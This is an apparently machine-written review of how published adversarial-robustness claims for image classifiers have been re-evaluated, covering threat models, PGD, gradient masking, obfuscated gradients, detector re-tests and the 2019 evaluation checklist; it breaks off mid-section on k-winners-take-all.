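# Re-evaluating published robustness claims in machine learning

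## What a robustness claim says and how an attack tests it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The same problem arises with language models, where an attacker words a request so that the model gives an answer it should refuse. Researchers who propose a defense normally report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack, or the share of attacks that succeed. Since 2017, other researchers have repeated many of these tests with stronger attacks or corrected code, and many of the defenses have proved much weaker than reported. Some of these re-evaluations also contained mistakes.

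### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, usually very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. In a standard example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took GoogLeNet, a classifier for photographs, and worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error. They then shifted every value by 0.007 in its harmful direction. This shift matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record and is too small for anyone to see, but it changed GoogLeNet's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with these labels.

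Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε × m × n. Each shift has a negligible effect, but an image has many thousands of values, and the shifts all change the sum in the same direction. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, so testing with it is a poor way to find the problem.

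Nobody can defend a classifier against unlimited changes, since an attacker could replace the image with a photograph of something else. A robustness claim therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The claim is that within those limits the model keeps a given accuracy, or the defense a given failure rate, against every attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a claim without stated limits is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute.

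In the simplest case, the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer. Someone defending a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that the detector classifies as harmless.

For images, the limit on what the attacker can change is usually a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest amount by which any pixel value may change. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, illustrates this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a black pixel may become as bright as 0.3 and a white one as dark as 0.7, and a human can still read the digit. Budgets for color photographs are much smaller. The public ranking *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues,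 2020) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Some threat models instead limit the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes), which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest hardly change.

The budget has to be small enough that the true label stays the same. A budget of 0.5 is too large, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform gray. The model must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy is at most 10%. Carlini notes that any higher reported accuracy at that budget proves an error in the evaluation, whatever the defense.

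Real attackers don't have to stay within a pixel budget, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is "highly limited". They defend it on the grounds that it is exact enough to test, and that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. But a high score at 8/255 is no evidence that a model can withstand more realistic changes, such as rotated pictures or stickers on road signs.

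NIST (2025), the US standards institute, now provides convenient terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, its architecture and any defense on it. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and at most can submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box covers the range in between. Most of the claims that researchers have re-evaluated are white-box claims, because they follow an old rule of cryptography called Kerckhoffs' principle. Under this rule, the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, and relies only on secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker cannot extract by querying. A defense can therefore rely on the secrecy of fresh random numbers for each input, but not on the secrecy of its algorithm.

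### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. An input that the model misclassifies without any attack counts as an error, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unaltered inputs. The definition needs adjusting for a model with a random component, since the model may classify the same input differently on different runs.

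*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench ranking at 8/255 has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The average robust accuracy of the 98 models there is 53.44%. The best undefended classifier gets 99.5% of the clean images right. After a decade of work, a change that people barely notice still defeats the best listed model on about a quarter of the images, and defenders give up several points of clean accuracy for the robustness they have.

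Other researchers report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that this rate and robust accuracy add up to 100% only for a model with perfect clean accuracy. For the model with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, subtracting the robust accuracy from 100% gives 24.7%. If the attacker only attempts images that the model classified correctly before the attack, the success rate is (93.6 − 75.28) / 93.6, or 19.6%. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which denominator each uses.

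### Projected gradient descent, step by step

To test a claim, an evaluator plays the attacker. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimization problem:

maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ in which no pixel moves by more than ε

Here x is the original image, y its true label and θ the model's parameters. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. The loss is more practical to work with than right and wrong answers because it varies smoothly and so has a gradient. The gradient contains a number for each pixel: its sign gives the direction to change the pixel to raise the loss, and its size gives how much the loss will respond.

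They solve the problem with projected gradient descent (PGD), though "ascent" would be more accurate because the attacker is trying to increase the loss. The method works as follows.

1. Start from a random point inside the allowed region around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point xₜ.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
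4. Project: put any pixel that has moved further than ε from its value in the original image back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, and if necessary begin again from another random start.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection must measure distance from the original image at every step. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 0 to 255 scale and the budget is 8, so values from 92 to 108 are allowed. The random start puts the pixel at 103, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. With steps of 2, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it stays. If a programmer mistakenly measured distance from the previous position, no step of 2 would exceed the budget, and the pixel would reach 143 after 20 steps. The attack would look very powerful, but it would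 be worthless as a test of the claim because the changes would be far larger than the budget allows.

The one-step attack on GoogLeNet, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is the special case of PGD with a single step of full size ε. Results from Mądry and colleagues for one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 show how much the extra steps matter. The network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten points.

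### Why a failed attack proves little

When an attack fails on an image, either there is no adversarial example within the budget or the attack missed one, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Proving that there is none would require ruling out every allowed change. Croce and colleagues note that for the usual budgets this problem is NP-hard (in effect, infeasible at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Random testing doesn't solve the problem either. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for that failure.

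What an attack does deliver is a bound. Every success is a definite counterexample, so the true robust accuracy is at most the figure the attack leaves. The opposite bound comes from a certificate, a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the model's answer on a given image. Hence:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Attacks and a proof together bound the robust accuracy of one MNIST model. The model's developers reported 96.38% at a budget of 0.3. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) lowered that figure to 93.96% with AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. A proof guarantees at least 93.32% against any attack within that budget, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%.

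Such a narrow gap is unusual. Certificates tend to be far too low, especially for models not trained with certification in mind, and each one covers only the images in its proof. Most published defenses have no certificate, only a record of failed attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

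Adding a stronger attack to those already tried on the same images can therefore lower the reported robust accuracy or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it, provided every attack stays within the threat model. If a re-evaluation of the same model on the same images correctly reports a higher figure, something in the earlier test was invalid, such as a change that exceeded the budget.

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between a model's true risk and the risk that a particular attack measures "obscurity". They advise asking whether any given evaluation would have detected adversarial inputs if there were any. This question is about the test, and one can often answer it without knowing how robust the model is.

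In image classification, attacks most commonly miss existing adversarial examples because of gradient masking. A defense masks its gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist nearby. This can be unintentional. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy that still scored 79.67% under a PGD-style attack with the usual loss. The model's raw class scores were so far apart that the probability of the true class was almost exactly 1, and the computer rounded most of the gradient to zero. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the model's decisions, but it made PGD effective again. Croce and Hein's full set of attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 40.22%.

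That repair is a simple example of an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. Depending on the defense, the attacker may change the loss, replace the gradient of a component that is hard to differentiate with that of a smooth substitute (BPDA), or average gradients over many random draws (EOT). Carlini and colleagues, whose paper includes a checklist for evaluators, consider testing with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Existing attacks and their default settings were developed in experiments on earlier defenses, so there is no reason to expect them to suit a new one.

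### Counting image by image

Since the claim covers every attacker, an input counts as robust only if every attack tried on it fails. For example, an evaluation might try two attacks on four images that the model classifies correctly without an attack.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | fails | no |
| 2 | succeeds | fails | no |
| 3 | fails | succeeds | no |
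| 4 | fails | fails | yes, so far |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Attack A is the stronger single attack and reduces the model's accuracy to 50%. Attack B alone leaves it at 75%, but B succeeds on an image that A misses, so together they reduce accuracy to 25%. Averaging the two attacks' results would give 62.5%, which is misleading because a real attacker would try B wherever A had failed. Let f(a(x)) be 1 if the model's answer on image x is correct after attack a, and 0 if it is wrong. The right quantity is the mean over images x of the minimum over attacks a of f(a(x)). Taking the mean for each attack first and then choosing the lowest gives 50% here, which overstates the model's robustness.

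One CIFAR-10 defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on it, and its accuracy under each was 79.28%, 39.99%, 32.34% and 20.44%. It classified only 18.50% of images correctly under all four. The first attack never succeeded, so anyone who relied on it alone would have concluded that the defense was perfect. The most effective attack was the only one that uses no gradients. By Carlini and colleagues' reasoning, this is strong evidence of gradient masking, because an attacker who can see the gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot.

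### Three ways a published number can be wrong

A robustness figure can mislead because the attack was weak, the code was faulty, or the results were poorly scored or compared. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) reports all of these problems in DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses that its developers presented at a leading security conference in 2019.

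The attacks were weak because the developers made their adversarial examples on undefended models and reused them against the defended ones, so none of the attacks were adapted to the defenses. The code was also faulty. DEEPSEC's version of FGSM succeeded 30.4% of the time on an MNIST model where Carlini's version reached 66%. The success rate also varied across 16 runs of DEEPSEC's code, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, enough to obscure many of the reported differences between attacks.

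The developers scored each defense by its average over many attacks, and even over different threat models, when they should have used the worst case. They also compared success rates with different denominators, which made a one-step attack called LLC look stronger than its iterative version, ILLC, against the same defense (39% to 16.3%). They had computed LLC's rate on only the 134 images where it had already worked against the undefended model, but ILLC's rate on all 1,000. In absolute numbers, LLC succeeded on about 52 images and ILLC on 163, which reverses the ranking.

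A weak attack can only make a defense look more robust than it is. Faulty code and faulty scoring can also make it look less robust, as with the pixel that drifted to 143. DEEPSEC also underrated defenses, by testing them against kinds of change that their designers had expressly excluded and with budgets as large as 0.6. That budget is more than an attacker needs to turn any image solid gray, and is enough to replace it with a faint version of a different picture.

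## 2017 to 2019: the first large re-evaluations and the checklist that followed

### Ten detectors

In 2016 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published an attack that defeated defensive distillation, a method that trains one network on the output probabilities of another. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues reported in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) that the attack succeeded 100% of the time on distilled networks, where other attacks had succeeded no more than 1% of the time. Other defenses that tried to classify adversarial images correctly had also failed, so several groups tried what looked like an easier task, detecting adversarial images so that the system could reject them. They kept the ordinary classifier and added a detector.

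Feinman and colleagues assumed that adversarial images lie outside the region that natural images occupy, and they used two measurements to detect this. The first, kernel density, compares an image's values in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. For the second, they ran the network 50 times, randomly switching off some of its units on each run (dropout), and measured how much the answers varied. They tested the measurements on images made with FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, one form of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time. Together, the two measurements reached a ROC-AUC of 85% to 93%, which is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random normal or noisy one.

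All of those attacks target only the classifier. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) considered an attacker who also targets the detector, a small network that takes input from the classifier's inner layers. Each step of their attack follows a weighted mix of the classifier's gradient and the detector's gradient. They then trained the detector to resist this attack.

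Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that there is a detector, an attacker who knows everything about it, and an attacker who knows how the designers trained it but has no access to the trained copy. Their attack looks for the smallest change that puts an image in a class of the attacker's choice, by minimizing

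‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the overall size of the change, ℓ is a loss that falls as the model favors the chosen class more, and c sets the balance between the two. The size of the change has no fixed limit, so nearly every attempt succeeds, and the useful measure of a defense is how large the change has to be. For an undefended MNIST network, the average change was 2.05.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. They confirmed that Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of images made with simple attacks such as FGSM. Against their own attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images. Another detector examined the network's hidden layers in stages, and its designers had reported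 that the first stage caught 80% of adversarial ImageNet pictures with no false alarms. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured a 62% detection rate with 37% false alarms. A statistical test that compares a whole batch of images with clean ones could not tell 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from normal ones.

One detector relied on the observation that adversarial images make unusual use of the last principal components, the directions in which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST but traced it to the dataset rather than to adversarial examples in general. Pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. The effect disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no black border. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by leaving the last principal components unchanged.

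To simulate an attacker with full knowledge, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single network, with "adversarial" as an eleventh class that scored highest whenever the detector raised an alarm. An attack on this network that reaches one of the ten real classes fools both parts. It succeeded every time against a detector trained on MNIST images, and the average change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, the change grew by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, which is still far too small to see. Blurring each image before classifying it gave no protection, because a blur is mathematically one more layer of the network and the attacker can include it when computing the gradient.

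Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector held up best. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images in the first attack, and would have seemed fairly strong if the evaluation had stopped there. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to their own loss function, in which the uncertainty term varied so much in size that no single value of the constant c could balance it. They replaced it with the sum of the ordinary losses over several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed an average change of 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to visible, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, which is five times the change needed without the defense but still invisible. They called the dropout detector the only defense of the ten that was "not completely broken". The kernel density detector forced visible changes on MNIST (3.81)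 but was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images scored as more normal than the originals.

The original figures were mostly correct for the attacks that the designers had run, but the designers wrongly treated those attacks as a fair sample of what an attacker could do. For example, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes how a detector network trained on adversarial images made with one ε can fail on images made with another, especially a smaller one.

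The re-test has limits. Seven of the ten detectors had no released code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it, so they rebuilt those seven. They found Metzen and colleagues' detector very hard to train, and they describe training it on a fixed set of adversarial images, without the hardening against a detector-aware attacker, so their figures for it apply to the unhardened version. They did discuss the defenses with several of the designers, including Metzen and Feinman, whom they thank in the paper. Carlini and Wagner included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show that some defenses failed even there, but later papers cited this as a precedent for testing against nothing stronger. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues asked people to stop doing so.

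### Obfuscated gradients

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues re-tested all nine white-box defenses without a proof of robustness that ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, had accepted that year. These defenses came with more serious evaluations. Evaluation took up about half of a typical paper, and many of the designers had used iterative attacks. Even so, the apparent robustness of seven of the nine came from what Athalye and colleagues named obfuscated gradients. This is the special case of gradient masking in which the design of the defense necessarily spoils the gradient, rather than the network happening to learn misleading gradients during training. They distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradients and had a technique for overcoming each.

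**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because part of the defense cannot be differentiated. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually changes no digits, so the gradient is zero. Occasionally it flips one digit, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

The remedy is BPDA. The attacker runs the real encoding forwards, so the model's answer and the loss are exact, but on the way back computes the gradient as if each digit rose along a smooth ramp. Many defenses allow an even simpler substitute. If a component g only cleans up the image, as JPEG compression does, then g(x) ≈ x and its derivative is roughly 1. The attacker can compute the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image g(x) and apply it to x directly:

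∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x)

Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but on average they lead in a useful direction. The real component has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against another defense, PixelDefend.

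The thermometer encoding paper tested its defense with a purpose-built attack, which left the model with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%. The paper also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify adversarial examples generated during training, and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The model had been trained only on examples from the paper's own attack, which was weaker than BPDA.

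**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that use fresh random numbers for each input. One of the nine randomly resizes the picture and pads it with zeros before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random size and position may be useless for the next. The remedy, EOT, attacks the average result over all the random transformations t, using the identity

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

The gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it at each step from a few random draws. The designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of transformations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Going through every transformation would be impossible, but sampling makes that unnecessary. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the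 model was wrong all ten times out of ten.

EOT later proved less essential than it had seemed. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), an article on the CleverHans machine learning security blog, describes new tests of randomized defenses that had been broken with EOT. Ordinary attacks worked well on most of them when run for more iterations with smaller steps. EOT helped only when the defense was sufficiently random, so the randomness had contributed less than defenders or attackers had supposed.

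**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a network many times in a loop before it classifies the image. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use such a loop to replace the input with a similar image that looks more like the training data. To differentiate through the loop, the attacker has to multiply a long chain of factors, and the product tends towards zero or grows without limit.

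The remedy here is reparameterization. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function that produces only images the loop g would leave unchanged. Then g(h(z)) = h(z), so f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), and the attacker can search over z with ordinary gradients, without differentiating through the loop. This works only if the loop leaves those images unchanged, and Defense-GAN's loop turned out to change them.

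The table gives the designers' figures and the re-test results. Where the designers had proposed combining a defense with adversarial training, both figures are for the defense without it. LID and SAP have no "reported" entry because their designers' tests do not yield a comparable figure.

| Defense | Data | Obfuscation | Reported accuracy | Accuracy in the 2018 re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 50% | 0% |
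| Input transformations | ImageNet | shattered | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | CIFAR-10 | shattered | – | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing | 96% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | about 46% | 47% |
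| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 16% | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues counted the first six as fully broken, including PixelDefend, which kept 9% accuracy. They counted Defense-GAN as partly broken. The two that held both use adversarial training. The cascade version held largely because its designers had claimed only 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training gives more than 70%. Their original tests had also used a strong attack. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) still names adversarial training as the notable exception among defenses without a proof, many of which have been broken.

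The designers of the input transformations, which include rebuilding a picture from patches of clean images, replied to Athalye and colleagues that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who did not know exactly how the patching worked. That may be true, but it is a weaker claim than the one in a white-box paper. LID's designers said they had never intended it as a defense, only as a way of studying adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues included it because LID's designers had also argued in their paper that an attacker could not easily evade it. Athalye and colleagues made adversarial images that the classifier was very confident about, without taking the detector into account, and the detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of clean images.

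### A faulty re-test and an unfinished one

Athalye and colleagues had reproduced the original figures with the original weak attacks, shown their results to the designers and published their code. In the slides for their conference talk, they acknowledged that they might still be wrong, and they were in fact wrong about SAP.

SAP randomly switches off units in each layer but is more likely to keep those with large values. It makes r random draws per layer, and a unit with probability p of being picked on each draw survives with probability 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. The designers set r to the width of the layer and averaged the network's output over many runs. Carlini, who rebuilt SAP for the 2018 paper, left out the averaging and then had to double r to match the designers' accuracy of about 83% on clean images. Doubling r keeps more units and makes the network less random, so the re-test attacked a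 weaker version of SAP than the designers' own.

Guneet Dhillon, SAP's lead designer, and Carlini published the correction together in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). They ran the 2018 attack on a correct version of SAP, and even after more than 10,000 steps it reached the attacker's chosen class less than half the time. Adversarial images made on the same network without SAP worked on the defended one 70% of the time, a clear sign that SAP was masking its gradients. So they used BPDA in a new way, with the full defense in the forward pass and the undefended network's gradients in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%.

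The 2018 conclusion about SAP was therefore correct, but the attack used to reach that conclusion did not support it. Dhillon and Carlini write that needing a different r should have revealed the mistake at the time. They found the mistake only because both teams had released their code.

Defense-GAN took until 2019 to break. It uses a generator, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. To classify an image, it searches for the z whose picture is closest to that image and classifies the picture instead. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial images exist among the generator's own pictures, so a perfect search would return them unchanged and the defense would have 0% accuracy. But the real search is inexact, and the slight changes it makes to these images often cause the attack to fail. They therefore used BPDA, which left the defense with 55% accuracy,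 and in their talk they named Defense-GAN as an open challenge.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) met the challenge in the July 2019 revision of *The Robust Manifold Defense*. They also searched among the generator's images, but added random noise to each candidate and averaged the loss over many draws, as in EOT. An image that stays adversarial under small random shifts can also survive the inexact search that Defense-GAN uses. Accuracy fell to 3% with the budget and settings of the 2018 re-test, and to 5% with the settings that Defense-GAN's designers recommend. The earlier 55% had measured how hard Defense-GAN's search was to attack, and was very weak evidence of how many adversarial images there were.

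### The 2019 guide, by the error each check detects

In February 2019 Carlini, Athalye and seven other researchers, including Goodfellow and Mądry, turned this experience into the guide *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They included every item in its checklist because they knew of several published evaluations whose flaw it would have revealed. Many of the checks compare two attacks, one of which should clearly do better. If that attack does worse, it is faulty.

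An iterative attack should beat a single-step one because it can use the same gradient information repeatedly. If it does worse, it is probably stuck or taking steps that are too large, and a plot of the loss at each step will often show which. Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows. Every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so an attack that does worse with the larger budget has missed adversarial examples that were available to it.

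If the size of the change is unlimited, an attack should reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker can replace the picture with one the model gets wrong. The only exception is a model that gives the same answer to everything. The Defense-GAN and LID papers both report results that fail this test. An unlimited attack on Defense-GAN succeeded only 30% of the time against the weakest version and less than 5% against the strongest. An unlimited attack aimed at LID's detector never succeeded. These results were a sign that the attacks had failed to optimize anything, but both papers treated them as a sign of strength.

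To find masked gradients, the guide recommends attacks that don't use the model's gradients. Some estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the output probabilities change. Others use only the predicted class and move along the boundary between two classes. An evaluator can also make adversarial images on a similar model and transfer them to the defended model. All of these attacks should do worse than a white-box attack, and they should succeed on very few images where it fails. The thermometer encoding paper's own results contained a warning sign, because transferred images reduced accuracy to 67% while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

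Gradient-free attacks can fail too. Rounding a model's output probabilities can defeat attacks that depend on them, and in 2019 most gradient-free attacks did badly against randomized models. The guide also suggests a cruder attack with random noise, trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If any of them fools the model where the main attack did not, the main attack needs fixing.

Stopping an attack too early is a simpler mistake. The evaluator should double the number of iterations and check whether the attack improves. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but gradient-free attacks can need over 100,000 queries, and attacking one defense required a million gradient steps. A designer cannot justify limiting the attacker to 100 steps, because almost any real attacker who can run 100 can also run 1,000.

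Ablations remove parts of a defense to find which one makes it appear to work. Designers often add a component for robustness and then make other changes to offset its side effects. If the attack still fails with the robustness component removed, one of those other changes is blocking it. Similarly, an attack on a randomized defense should succeed once the random numbers are fixed at one value. If it doesn't, something other than randomness is blocking it. New attacks also need testing, because it is easy to design one that never works. The guide recommends trying them first on a defense that others have already broken or on a model built to be weak.

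### The solid-gray bound

One check on a reported accuracy requires neither attack code nor access to the model. With ten equally common classes, true accuracy under attack cannot exceed 10% at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same gray one, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the gray value, 0.5. A model that assigns the gray image to one class is right only on the tenth of the images that belong to that class.

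Randomness doesn't help the defender. If the model assigns the gray image to class k with probability pₖ, its expected accuracy is the sum of pₖ/10 over the ten classes, which is again 10% because the probabilities add up to 1. If the classes are unequal in size, the highest expected accuracy is the largest class's share of the images.

The guide asks for a curve of accuracy against budget that extends until the attack succeeds completely, even though nobody would seriously defend a classifier at a budget of 0.5. A reader can then check the curve against the bound at 0.5. In 2024 Carlini applied this check to SABRE, whose designers had reported over 60% accuracy at that budget. A similar limit holds for the overall size of the change. Half of all MNIST digits are within a distance of 9 of a picture of a different digit, so the true median distance to the nearest adversarial example cannot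 exceed 9.

### Released code and comparison with prior work

None of these checks can expose a difference between the defense in the paper and the one in the experiments. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers to release their source code and the exact trained model that produced the published figures. They also ask for a one-line script that runs the complete defense on a single image, because code written for fast bulk evaluation is often hard for outsiders to follow. Only four of the nine ICLR defenses had complete code available when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper. They spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them, and the SAP error came out of that rebuilding.

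The guide tells designers to compare a new defense with the corrected results of earlier ones. If a designer reported 99% for an earlier defense and someone later reduced it to 80%, the new paper has to use 80%, because the original result is wrong. Designers should also look for earlier defenses that resemble their own and try whatever broke them. Existing attacks, unmodified, have broken many defenses. For detectors and other defenses that can refuse to answer, accuracy is not enough, and designers should also show how many clean images the defense rejects at each setting. Carlini and Wagner had asked in 2017 for at least the detection rate at 1% false alarms. Most of the detectors they tested would have done poorly by that measure.

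The guide also applies to attackers, who have to stay within the original paper's threat model when they re-evaluate a defense. If the designers claim robustness only to changes below a certain overall size, a successful attack that instead limits the change to each pixel may be useful to know about, but it doesn't refute the claim.

Carlini and colleagues warn against treating the list as a test to pass. They call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" because a worthless defense could satisfy all of them, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, among the strongest defenses known at the time, did not satisfy them all. The checks can show that an attack is faulty, but to repair it, someone must work out why the particular defense stops it and design an attack accordingly. In 2020, re-evaluators documented that designers who tried this often made their attacks too weak. The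 guide had already recommended independent re-evaluation, even of defenses whose designers had followed all its advice. In 2019 there was about one paper re-evaluating defenses for every ten that proposed them.

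## 2020 to 2022: attacks designed for each defense, and standard attack suites

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defenses in 2017 came with a test in which the designers attacked their own defense using what they knew about how it worked. A third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them with well-known techniques such as BPDA and EOT. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

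Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defenses before testing them, to illustrate different ideas, and published every result. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied and confirmed the findings. Tramèr and colleagues' summary credits all thirteen with attempting an adaptive test, which is a little generous because they also note that the designers of three defenses made no explicit attempt.

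### k-winners-take-all

In an ordinary network, a unit usually passes on its value if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise. A defense called k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and a layer has the values 0.9, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.1. It passes on 0.9, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.51, the layer passes on 0.9, 0, 0.51 and 0 instead. The later layers receive a very different input, and the loss jumps. The designers intended this because it makes the gradient useless, so k-WTA is deliberate gradient masking.

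Xiao and colleagues reported 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for a network that combined k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) with adversarial training. But they ran their gradient attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also tried adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transferred images usually succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly disprove a claim of 50% accuracy.

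Tramèr and colleagues began with 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. The loss fluctuated instead of rising, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance. When they plotted the loss along a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%, they saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient gives the slope of the flat stretch at the current input but no information about the jumps around it.

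They therefore changed the objective from the loss at a single point to the average loss in the area around it:

maximize E[L(f(x′ + δ), y)] over random noise δ

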